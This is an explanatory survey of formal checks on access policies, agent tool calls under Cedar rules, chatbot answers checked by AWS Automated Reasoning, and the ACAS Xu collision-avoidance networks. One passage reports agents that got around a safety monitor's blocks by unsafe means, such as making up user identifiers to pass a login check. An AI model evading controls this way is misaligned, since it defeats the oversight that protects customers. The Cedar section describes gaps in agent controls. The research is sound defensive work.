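If several branches stay open, the new credentials must close all of them, so the procedure joins the branches' answers with "and". For a policy with the rules q → p and (r ∧ s) → p, a request for p gives p ∨ q ∨ (r ∧ s). The requester needs either q, or both r and s.

The abductive answer comes from the same failed proof as the countermodel, but a person can act on it by asking Alice, Bob or the administrator. Its first option is circular, since it amounts to "you may delete the file if the file should be deleted", and a system that shows the answer to users ought to leave that option out. Genovese and colleagues prove that adding the suggested credentials always makes the request succeed. They don't prove that the answer contains every credential that would work, and they exclude new delegations because these are harder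 to justify. If Carol wanted to delete the file, the answer would never include letting her speak for Bob, even if that were the sensible solution. An attacker could also use the answer to learn whose account to take over, so an organisation may not want to show it to everyone.

Now suppose Alice signs a statement that the file should be deleted. Because she speaks for Bob, Bob says so too. In this logic, the administrator then says that Bob says so, and by rule 2 the administrator says "delete". By rule 1, "delete" is then true. Saturation finds this result without anyone asking about the deletion. It runs the search on the rules and Alice's statement with nothing to refute, collects all the resulting models, and keeps the basic statements that are true at the starting world in every model. Here there is only one model, with one world, and "delete" is true in it. An administrator could use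 a list of these statements to turn a policy into a simple table of permissions, and might spot permissions that nobody intended.

Genovese and colleagues had not implemented any of the three procedures and warned that they might be slow. They expected existing saturation engines to be faster, though less general.

### Describing everything that a policy allows

A policy that allows too much is harder to notice than one that allows too little, because nobody complains when a request goes through. A solver can return one offending request, such as a stranger downloading a payroll file, but an administrator who then blocks that file still doesn't know what else is exposed. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes the whole set of files and other resources a policy makes accessible.

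In their example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics from her storage on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. One statement in her policy allows anyone to fetch anything. Another denies everything *except* the .mp3 files in one folder and the .txt files in another. AWS allows a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, so together they should publish only those files. The double negative makes this difficult to check by eye. PolicySummarizer works in four steps:

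1. It translates the policy into a formula and builds a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text character by character and here accepts exactly the allowed requests.
2. It keeps only the part about resources and converts it into a regular expression, a notation for text patterns. The musician's expression is exact but more than 4,000 characters long.
3. A language model rewrites the expression in a shorter form.
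4. The tool counts the texts that match both expressions and divides by the number that match at least one. If this similarity score is below a threshold chosen by the user, the tool discards the short version and returns the exact one.

For the musician, the result is a short pattern that covers her two folders and scores 1.0. The language model only improves the presentation. When Vatsa and colleagues gave reasoning models the policies and asked whether particular requests would be allowed, the models were right only 59% to 68% of the time.

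Because the number of possible texts is infinite, the tool bases the score only on those up to a fixed length, which is 100 characters for AWS. Almost all of these are close to 100 characters long, because there are far more long texts than short ones. In a policy that opens whole folders, a summary that omits one exposed payroll file can therefore score almost 1. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1 for reviews where security matters.

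They tested the tool on policies from three cloud providers:

| Provider | Policies | Exact match | Little or no overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 546 | 497 | 27 |
| Microsoft Azure | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| Google Cloud | 100 | 94 | 5 |

The mean score was 0.93, but hardly any policy scored near it because the short version was usually either exact or useless. These results are the best of five attempts for each policy. The AWS policies are 41 examples from user forums and altered copies of them, and the others are built-in roles with randomly assigned users, so real company policies may be harder.

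Vatsa and colleagues also tried having a solver list 1,000 allowed requests, from which the language model had to infer the full set. On the 41 original policies, this scored 0.32, compared with 0.89 when the 1,000 examples came from the automaton's expression.

In a user study, 41 graduate students and current or former software engineers first answered questions using the raw policy files, then answered the same questions with PolicySummarizer:

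| Task | Correct with raw files | Correct with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List everything that an over-broad policy exposes | 61% | 100% |
| Name one exposed path outside the expected storage area | 71% | 85% |
| List the paths that a change added | 44% | 95% |
| List the paths that a change removed | 39% | 93% |

In the last two tasks, the right answer was "none", because the two versions of the policy differed in wording but allowed the same requests. Many participants saw differences that weren't there.

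Since everyone used the tool second, some of the improvement may come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimated the effect of practice from the second task, the only one where the improvement was not statistically significant. The number of people who got that task wrong fell from 12 to six. If practice had also corrected half of the wrong answers in the hardest task, about 28 people would have been right, but 38 were. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. But the tool displays the differences between the two versions, so participants mainly had to read the answer off the screen. Vatsa and colleagues didn't test whether an administrator would notice that a policy differs from what they wanted.

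### Cedar rules for AI agents

The same kind of policy can control which tools an AI agent may use. Cedar, an open-source permission language developed by AWS, has rules that permit or forbid an action under certain conditions. A request succeeds if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service in which a gateway checks an agent's tool calls against Cedar rules. Administrators can write the rules in plain English, and the service translates them into Cedar.

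AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains the translation. A language model drafts the rules. Cedar's validator then checks that every tool and parameter they mention exists, and a solver looks for logical faults such as these:

| Fault | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A rule can never apply | It permits a refund if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum |
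| A rule always applies | It permits a discount if the order quantity is at least 100 or below 100 |
| One rule cancels another | One permits Gold customers refunds under $100, while another forbids them refunds under $500 |

If the solver finds a fault when someone attaches the rules to a gateway, the operation fails and returns a description of the problem. The output for policy changes is less informative. In another of AWS's examples, an administrator narrows the exception that blocks discounts on limited-edition products, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The analysis labels the new policy "more permissive" for discounts. AWS explains in the accompanying text that an order of 73 limited-edition items would now get a discount, but the tool's table contains no such example. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows a similar table for a photo-sharing app, where a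 rewritten policy was "less permissive" because it locked owners out of their own private photos. A developer would have to work out the lockout from the rules.

Cedar's solver can supply a concrete request as a counterexample. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) starts with a policy that lets any user of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses, and checks whether it denies every request. The solver's raw answer assigns properties to infinitely many courses and makes one category its own ancestor, which Cedar does not allow. A program called an extractor keeps the values that matter to the policy, repairs the rest and returns a finite counterexample in which an arbitrary user, Alice, takes the course "Lean 101". Torlak proves that, if the solver is correct, the policy allows every request that this analysis returns as a counterexample.

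*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's own tools check for syntax errors, contradictions and vacuous rules, and the system returns any error messages to the model for up to three further attempts. These checks can't establish whether a rule matches the English text it came from, so the system uses a second language model to judge that.

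Mondl and colleagues applied their rules to recorded runs of agents working with medical records. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. They present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. But a system that blocked every change would score 100%, and they did not measure how much legitimate work the rules prevented. The rule requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity and the rule requiring the user to confirm each account for 416 refusals.

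Every rule in this system has an English description and a reference to its source, which makes it easy to explain why a forbid rule blocked a call. But AWS's gateway also refuses any call that no rule permits. In that case there is no rule to cite, and an abductive answer about what was missing would help the user more.

AutoCedar (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026, *AUTOCEDAR*) adds a reviewed target between the English text and the policy. A person or a language model approves small pieces of the intended policy, each linked to a sentence in the text. The system uses these pieces to calculate "floors", the requests the policy must allow, and "ceilings", the limits on what it may allow. A language model then writes the policy, and Cedar's solver compares the policy with the target.

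In one example, band members and the producer may download songs from an album, but nobody may download a song under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the finished policy, the solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed song, and AutoCedar added a message that the policy was too permissive and needed tightening. If a policy refuses something that a floor (a minimum it must allow) requires, the instruction is to loosen the policy. If the approved conditions contradict each other, AutoCedar finds a minimal set of conflicting conditions, so that removing any one of them resolves the conflict. This feedback is mainly for the language model that writes the policy, though a person could read it too.

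### Correct checks of the wrong rules

The solver checks the same rules that the permission engine runs, so anyone can replay a counterexample by submitting the request to the engine. A small gap remains between the checked model and the real system. Torlak's proofs cover a version of the analysis written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but AWS runs a translation of it into another programming language. Developers test the two versions against each other daily.

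The engine relies on facts from elsewhere. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from the login, which the agent cannot change, but the agent itself supplies the order quantity. If the agent enters 50 when the customer ordered 5, the rule permits a discount the customer shouldn't get. Cedar also doesn't keep a record of earlier calls. In the medical example, separate code has to read the conversation and record whether the user has confirmed a change, and Cedar receives only the resulting "true" or "false". A mistake in that code leads to a wrong decision even if the rule is correct. AWS has since added a second language for rules about the order of actions, such as logging in before reading data. AWS introduces it in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

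Missing rules have different effects in the two systems. AWS's gateway blocks whatever the rules don't mention, so an omission is likely to show up as a refusal that somebody complains about. Mondl and colleagues start from a rule that permits everything and then add prohibitions. Four of the eight sections in their medical policy produce no Cedar rules because they cover things like the agent's tone and clinical reasoning. An agent can ignore those sections without the engine detecting it.

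The largest gap is between the rules and what the administrator meant. Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy for comparison. It produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed every check but were wrong because the target they were checked against was wrong. In 16 of them, the target required the policy to allow requests it should have refused.

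In the album example, such an error can arise if the system represents "band member" as a job title, because members of any band could then download the songs. If it links each album to its own band, only the right people can. Both versions are valid Cedar, and no later check can determine which one the musician meant, so the reviewer has to notice the difference. Before enforcing new rules, an administrator can run them in AWS's log-only mode to see how they would affect real traffic. This reveals the mistake only if someone from another band tries to download a song.

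Nobody has yet shown that human reviewers would catch such errors in AutoCedar. In the album example, a language model did the reviewing. When 14 people compared finished policies, they preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, but they did not review the targets the policies came from.

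## A chatbot's answers checked against a written policy

Cedar can compare a tool call directly with a rule, but a chatbot's answer is harder to check because both the answer and the policy it should follow are ordinary prose. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS released for general use in August 2025, translate both into logic and use a solver to check whether the answer follows from the policy. If it doesn't, the solver can return a set of values describing a customer for whom the answer would be wrong.

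An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the service with a park's price list:

- Regular admission costs $50. In the low season it costs 75% of that.
- Seniors get a 40% discount. Anyone who gets a discount also pays a flat $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee in credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in packs of five. Using them caps the discount at 25%.
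- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

### From the policy to variables and rules

The company first uploads its policy document. The service splits it into short passages, and a language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express. It turns them into variables, each with a type and an English description, and into rules that connect the variables. One of the park's rules is:

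(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))

This notation, called SMT-LIB, puts the operator first. The rule means that in low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. If the language model writes something malformed, the service sends it the error message with a request to fix it.

Different passages may use different names for the same thing, or the same name for different things. The service therefore merges variables with similar meanings and renames those that share only a name. The result is the policy model. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

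Experts can then choose to vet the policy model. An automatic check warns them about unused variables, contradictory rules and groups of rules that have no variables in common. They can read the rules in structured English produced from fixed templates, so no language model can add anything to it. They can also write test questions with the verdicts they expect, or have the solver generate situations and judge for themselves whether each one should be possible. If a written test gives the wrong result, either the rules or the translation of the test may be at fault. Generated situations are already in logic and need no translation, so a wrong one points to an error in the rules.

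### From an answer to a verdict

When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into premises P, which are the facts about the case, and a conclusion C, which is the chatbot's claim. For the senior, these are:

- P: ageClass = SENIOR, isLowSeason = true, totalAdmissionFund = 35.4
- C: not isEntryAllowed

In the strictest setting, three language models translate the exchange separately, and a solver compares the meanings of the translations. The confidence score for a pair P and C is the share of translations that imply "if P, then C" without ruling out P. If two models write "entry is not allowed" and the third writes "entry is allowed", the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the service reports an ambiguous translation and returns two competing versions, with a situation in which they differ.

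If the models agree, the solver compares the translation with the policy model M. In the table, ⊨ means "guarantees", so M ∧ P ⊨ C means C is true in every situation that fits both the policy and the premises P.

| Verdict | Condition | What the service returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: no situation that the policy allows fits the premises | The rules that conflict |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the conclusion is false in every situation that fits | The rules that the answer contradicts |
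| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the conclusion is true in every situation that fits | The rules that prove the answer |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P guarantees neither C nor ¬C | One situation where the answer is true and one where it is false |

The service tests for Impossible first because any conclusion, even a wrong one, follows from contradictory premises. When an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict applies to the whole answer, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

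"Satisfiable" means that the answer could be wrong, even though the word sounds like approval. A situation where the answer is wrong is a counterexample. If the answer is Invalid, every situation that fits the premises is a counterexample. The rules are then more useful than a counterexample, because a single situation would not show that the answer is wrong in all of them.

Sometimes the returned rules reveal a fault in the policy model. An and colleagues tested the refund policy of the airline Ryanair on the case of a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that then departed. The chatbot correctly said that the passenger could have a refund, but the service returned Impossible with two rules. One denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and the other granted refunds to anyone denied boarding. The document states the general rule at the beginning and lists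 the exceptions later, and the translation into the policy model had missed the connection between them.

### Why "not enough" does not follow

For the senior at the park, the verdict is Satisfiable. The difference between the two situations is whether the senior uses credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
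| With the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid in cash before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| **Total with 10% tax** | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

Without credits, the senior is 35 cents short. With 15 credits, the visit costs about six cents less than the budget, so "not enough" does not follow. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two language models from 2025, judged the chatbot's answer valid. They identified that credits reduce the discount, but concluded without calculating the total that using credits would cost more.

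The solver's own output is much harder to follow than the table. It gives finalAdmissionFee as 38.125 when the senior gets in and 35.75 when the senior doesn't, so the higher fee seems to be the affordable one, even though both are above the budget. But 38.125 is the fee before tax and before the credits are subtracted, while 35.75 already includes tax. An and colleagues do not mention this difference. The fees before tax are $38.125 and $32.50, and the senior would actually spend $35.3375 and $35.75, respectively.

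Other values in the assignment also need explaining. The value creditUnit = 3 means three packs of five credits. The value cashAmount = 23.181 is more than the $23.125 in cash that the senior needs to pay before tax. It appears to be the most the senior *could* pay, because a budget of $35.40 covers $32.18 before tax, and $9 of that goes on credits. Adding the 15 credits gives 38.181, just above the fee of 38.125. A customer would more easily understand "You can get in if you buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the rest in cash, which comes to $35.34 with tax," and anyone with the price list could check it by hand.

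The counterexample also depends on what "final expense" means. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the senior spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, the senior would pay $35.9375 with 15 credits. The formal rule limits credits to half of the pre-tax fee, so buying more wouldn't help, and the chatbot's answer would be correct. The solver's result can't show which reading the park intended.

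### How often the verdicts are right

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a benchmark they built from existing questions about 59 documents. It has 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve, most of which they made by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. They checked every answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the policy models beforehand.

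At the strictest setting, the service approved 169 correct answers and 10 that it should have rejected. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of *all* decisions that wrongly approve an answer, so the service's soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. By this definition, a system that approves nothing would score 100%, and one that approves everything would score 99.4% if only 0.6% of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

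The service approved only 14.9% of the correct answers (its recall), and 42.4% of all its decisions were right (its accuracy). The table compares it with language models acting as judges, which read the policy and the answer and give a verdict without a solver. Precision is the share of approvals that were right.

| Method | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
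| Automated Reasoning checks, all three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| The same, two of three agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% |
| The same, a single translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| Approving nothing | 100% | – | 0% | 33.0% |

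With a single translation, the service performed about as well as the three judges. Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also cut correct ones from 317 to 169. The judge with extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, approved 622 answers correctly and 49 wrongly. About 93% of its approvals were therefore correct, compared with 94% for the service with three translations. Its soundness is lower mainly because it approved far more answers. The only other method to exceed 99% soundness was LINC, an earlier system that also combines language models with a theorem prover. It approved 6.6% of the correct answers and failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases.

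An and colleagues argue that a wrong approval in banking or healthcare does more harm than an unnecessary rejection, which only sends the answer back for revision or to a human. Their argument is reasonable if somebody can handle the rejections. On this benchmark, the service would have rejected about 85% of the correct answers.

Amazon's advertising suggests a much higher recall than the 14.9% measured on the benchmark. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) has the figure in its title. Neither describes a test behind it. Most people would take "detecting correct responses" to mean recall, but the paper's own 99% figure is for soundness. A later post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement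 in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to "unambiguous translations", which excludes cases where the language models disagree.

Vetting seems to help. For the Ryanair policy, An and colleagues compared an unvetted policy model with one that people had spent several hours correcting. On 62 test statements and answers, vetting reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. But only about a third of these tests were new to the people doing the vetting, so the improvement on other questions may be smaller.

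### Whether the feedback improves answers

A strict check is of little use if nothing better replaces the answers it rejects. Dantas and colleagues report a similar problem with agents that carry out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without a safety violation, even though a monitor blocked 94% of their unsafe actions. The agents got around the blocks in other unsafe ways, such as making up user identifiers to pass a login check.

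An and colleagues tested whether a language model could use the solver's feedback to correct rejected answers. They collected policies from six businesses and vetted the policy models. After three rounds of revision, the share of Valid answers had risen from 9% to 46%. The success rate over five rounds depended on the original verdict:

| Original verdict | Became Valid within five rounds |
| --- | --- |
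| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translation possible | 40.0% |
| Ambiguous translation | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Most of the overall gain came from Satisfiable answers. The two contrasting situations show which condition is missing, and the language model can add it. When the translation failed or was ambiguous, the policy model was often at fault, for example because it lacked a variable or had two with overlapping meanings. Rewording the answer did little to help.

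A Valid answer may not be useful. The park's chatbot could say "$35.40 is not enough if you don't use credits" or "$35.40 is enough if you buy 15 credits". Both follow from the price list, but only the second helps the senior get into the park. An and colleagues did not measure whether the revised answers still helped the person who asked.

The service also graded the revisions that its own feedback had produced. In a separate experiment on ConditionalQA-logic, An and colleagues had other checkers grade the final answers. Up to ten rounds of revision raised the share that the service rated Valid from 10.5% to 23.6%. The panel of three language-model judges disagreed with roughly 43% of the service's approvals, or about 10% of all the answers. The judges make mistakes too, so this doesn't show that 43% of the approvals were wrong.

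The service was much better than the other methods at rejecting answers to questions that the documents don't answer. After revision, it approved one of 14 such answers. The three judges approved nine when they supplied both the feedback and the verdicts, and the remaining methods approved all 14.

### What a Valid verdict leaves unchecked

The service checks the text of each answer, so it doesn't need a surrogate model of the chatbot. The remaining risk is that the policy or the answer is mistranslated. Agreement among the three language models tests only the translation of the answer. If the policy model contains a wrong rule, the verdict can still be wrong even when all three translate the exchange perfectly.

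To help people find such errors, AWS produces a fidelity report for each new policy model. The report divides the source document into single statements and links every rule and variable to the statements that support it. A coverage score from 0 to 1 indicates how much of the document the policy model represents, and an accuracy score indicates how closely the rules match the document's meaning. The links are meant to let people who know the subject but not formal logic check the rules against a text they already know (AWS, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026).

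When each rule links to a single statement, readers can miss errors in how the statements fit together. In the Ryanair case, one sentence supports the rule that denies refunds and another supports the rule for passengers denied boarding. Each rule looks correct beside its own sentence, and readers can see the mistake only by reading the two together.

A policy model can also lack a variable for something that matters. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy accepts late homework with a doctor's note but has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the verdict may be Valid, even though the solver has proved only that a student with a doctor's note can submit late. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as an untranslated premise, which AWS advises developers to treat as a warning. The service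 reports its findings but doesn't block anything, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so a program that checks only for the word "Valid" would let the answer through.

Incomplete variable descriptions cause subtler errors. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a variable called tenureMonths, the number of months an employee has worked. If the description doesn't mention converting years to months, a language model may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. If all three models make this mistake, the confidence score is 1.0 and the employee may wrongly lose a benefit that requires a year's service.

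*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (AWS, June 2026) introduced two automatic ways to repair a policy model. One changes the rules until they pass the customer's tests. In AWS's example, a chatbot tells a part-time employee who has worked there for eight months that they qualify for parental leave. The correct verdict is Invalid, but the check returns Valid because the only relevant rule requires six months of employment and does not mention part-time work. The system proposes a correction, shows how it would affect every saved test, and applies it only after a person accepts it.

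The repaired rules can pass the tests and still misstate parts of the document that the tests don't cover. AWS recommends comparing the fidelity reports from before and after the repair, and looking more closely if the accuracy score has dropped.

The other method rewrites variable descriptions so that the language models agree more often. It might add the conversion from years to months, or merge two variables that both mean length of service. This reduces the number of ambiguous verdicts, but if the policy itself can be read two ways, the new description may lead the models to agree on the wrong reading. The person who approves the change needs to know which reading the company intended.

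### How often translations go wrong

Dantas and colleagues call translation into logic the main bottleneck in verifying agents. They report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL are correct. These figures come from a benchmark in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), where the language model GPT-4o scored 24.8% without extra training and the best of the models trained on the task scored 34.2%.

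Each item describes a planning problem in English, such as stacking blocks into towers. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were grammatical and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A successful plan is therefore weak evidence that the translation is correct, because the planner may have solved a different problem. Zuo and colleagues test the meaning by turning the translation and a correct version into graphs of objects and facts, adding facts that the goal implies but leaves unstated, and checking whether the two graphs have the same structure. This check accepts different wordings of the same goal and, where the English names no particular blocks, any suitable choice of blocks.

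These percentages are a poor guide to current systems. They come from 2024 models working on three simple kinds of planning problem, which are quite different from company policies. By September 2026, *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that leading models routinely translated informal goals for video-game tests with high accuracy. Some still made subtle errors, and some of the English goals were ambiguous. For translations into temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues found no study with a rate of errors in meaning below 10% across open-ended subjects.

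### Translating there and back

Zuo and colleagues could measure errors because they had a correct version of every problem. A company translating its own policy usually has no such reference. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a test that doesn't need one:

1. A language model translates the original English rule into logic.
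2. It translates the result back into English, without seeing the original.
3. It translates the new English version into logic again.
4. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent.

If the two formulas differ, the solver can return a situation where one is true and the other false. A language model then looks for the step where the meaning changed, and the system repairs that step and reruns the later ones. Researchers can test an explanation of a counterexample in a similar way, by translating it back into logic.

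Amrollahi and colleagues applied the test to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two versions were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the subject. After up to three rounds of repair, they were equivalent for 78.9% to 94.7%. Results were best when GPT-5.2 translated and Claude located the errors.

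GPT-5.2 was poor at locating its own errors. It identified the first translation as the source of the error in 83% of the repair rounds for traffic rules and 97% for the others. The instructions told it to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. In the traffic-rule cases that the researchers re-examined, the share fell from 84% to 9% when they asked it to consider all the steps together. A plausible explanation of where a translation went wrong may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the actual error.

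The rules that still failed often had exceptions, nested conditions or thresholds that depended on another value. Ryanair's refund policy and the park's price list have the same features.

Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare the original English with the version from step 2. The model labeled the two versions contradictory or unrelated 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the solver's test as for those that passed. But it flagged about 16% of the rules that passed. Some of these may be false alarms, since the model is unreliable on legal text.

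The solver's test cannot detect an error that both logical versions share. Suppose the first translation of the park's price list omits the 25% cap on discounts for people who use credits. The new English version and the second translation then lack the cap too, and the solver finds the two translations equivalent. Without the cap, 15 credits would bring the senior's total to $29.15. If the chatbot correctly told the senior that $30 was not enough, the verdict would be Satisfiable, and the counterexample would describe a visit at a price the park doesn't offer.

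## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: counterexamples made of numbers

Price lists and refund policies have to be translated into logic before a solver can check them. A neural network that processes measurements needs much less translation, because its inputs and outputs are already numbers. The counterexample also consists of numbers. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked it in *Reluplex* (2017) with a solver they had built for the purpose.

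The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers worried was too large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a fault at an input that nobody tried.

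### The rules and the failures

Each network has five inputs:

| Input | Unit |
| --- | --- |
| Distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder | feet |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| Own speed | feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | feet per second |

Two further facts determine which network to use: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score. The network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 units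 in total.

Katz and colleagues tested ten rules. Six held on every network they were tested on, and the solver found counterexamples to two others. It ran out of time on another rule, and on four of the 45 networks tested for the remaining one.

One of the rules that failed requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The formal version defines "far away" as 55,947.691 feet or more. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may get another turning advisory even if the intruder is miles away. The rule was at fault because it didn't allow for this bias.

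The other failure was real and involved a rule for intruders that are behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction. If there is plenty of vertical separation and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat it or give the all-clear. After about 11 hours, the solver found five input values for which one of the other three advisories had the lowest score. Katz and colleagues do not print the values. They report that the network disagreed with the lookup table at that point, that simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and that retraining would address it.

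### Splitting each unit into two cases

The search is slow because each of the network's 300 units can behave in two ways. A unit calculates a weighted sum z of the values from the previous layer, then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so once a solver has fixed the case for every unit, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits.

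Two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not solve any of eight simple test problems on these networks within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, because it avoids most of the splits. It starts with values that may violate the ReLU function at some units and repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also tracks the smallest and largest values each z can take. If z cannot be negative, only the active case is left and no split is necessary. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

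Most leading tools now use branch and bound. They calculate guaranteed limits on the output for a whole range of inputs, usually on graphics processors. If the limits satisfy the rule, that range needs no further checking. If not, the tool splits a unit or the range and calculates tighter limits for each part.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools in this annual competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, in less than two minutes each. The rules held in 139 checks and failed in 47. The competition applies the first four rules to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had left out, so the 47 failures don't mean that the tools found dozens of new faults.

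The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It had also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new. Its developers had an AI coding agent write it in two months, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8.

The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, still far fewer than a large language model, and the rules for it concern small changes to single images. Factors other than size also make checking difficult. In a set of 60 problems with image classifiers, the best tool settled 38. Of the 60 problems, 36 were chosen because α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds to settle them or had failed to.

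### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The rule is that y must be at most 0.5. Suppose a solver returns x₁ = 0.63 and x₂ = 0.12. The first unit receives 0.63 − 0.12 = 0.51 and outputs 0.51. The second receives 0.63 + 0.12 − 1 = −0.25 and outputs 0. So y = 0.51, which breaks the rule.

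With two units there are only four cases, and in each of them y is a linear formula:

| First unit | Second unit | y | The rule fails if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| active | inactive | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 |
| active | active | 1 − 2x₂ | x₂ < 0.25 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | never |
| inactive | active | 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0 | never |

The first two rows turn out to have the same description. In the first row, the second unit is inactive, so x₁ is at most 1 − x₂. A breach also needs x₁ to be more than x₂ + 0.5. Both can be true only if x₂ + 0.5 < 1 − x₂, which means that x₂ < 0.25. In the second row, x₁ is at least 1 − x₂, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 − 2x₂, and this is more than 0.5 whenever x₂ < 0.25. The rule therefore fails exactly when

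x₂ < 0.25 and x₁ > x₂ + 0.5

On a graph, this is a four-sided region with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.25).

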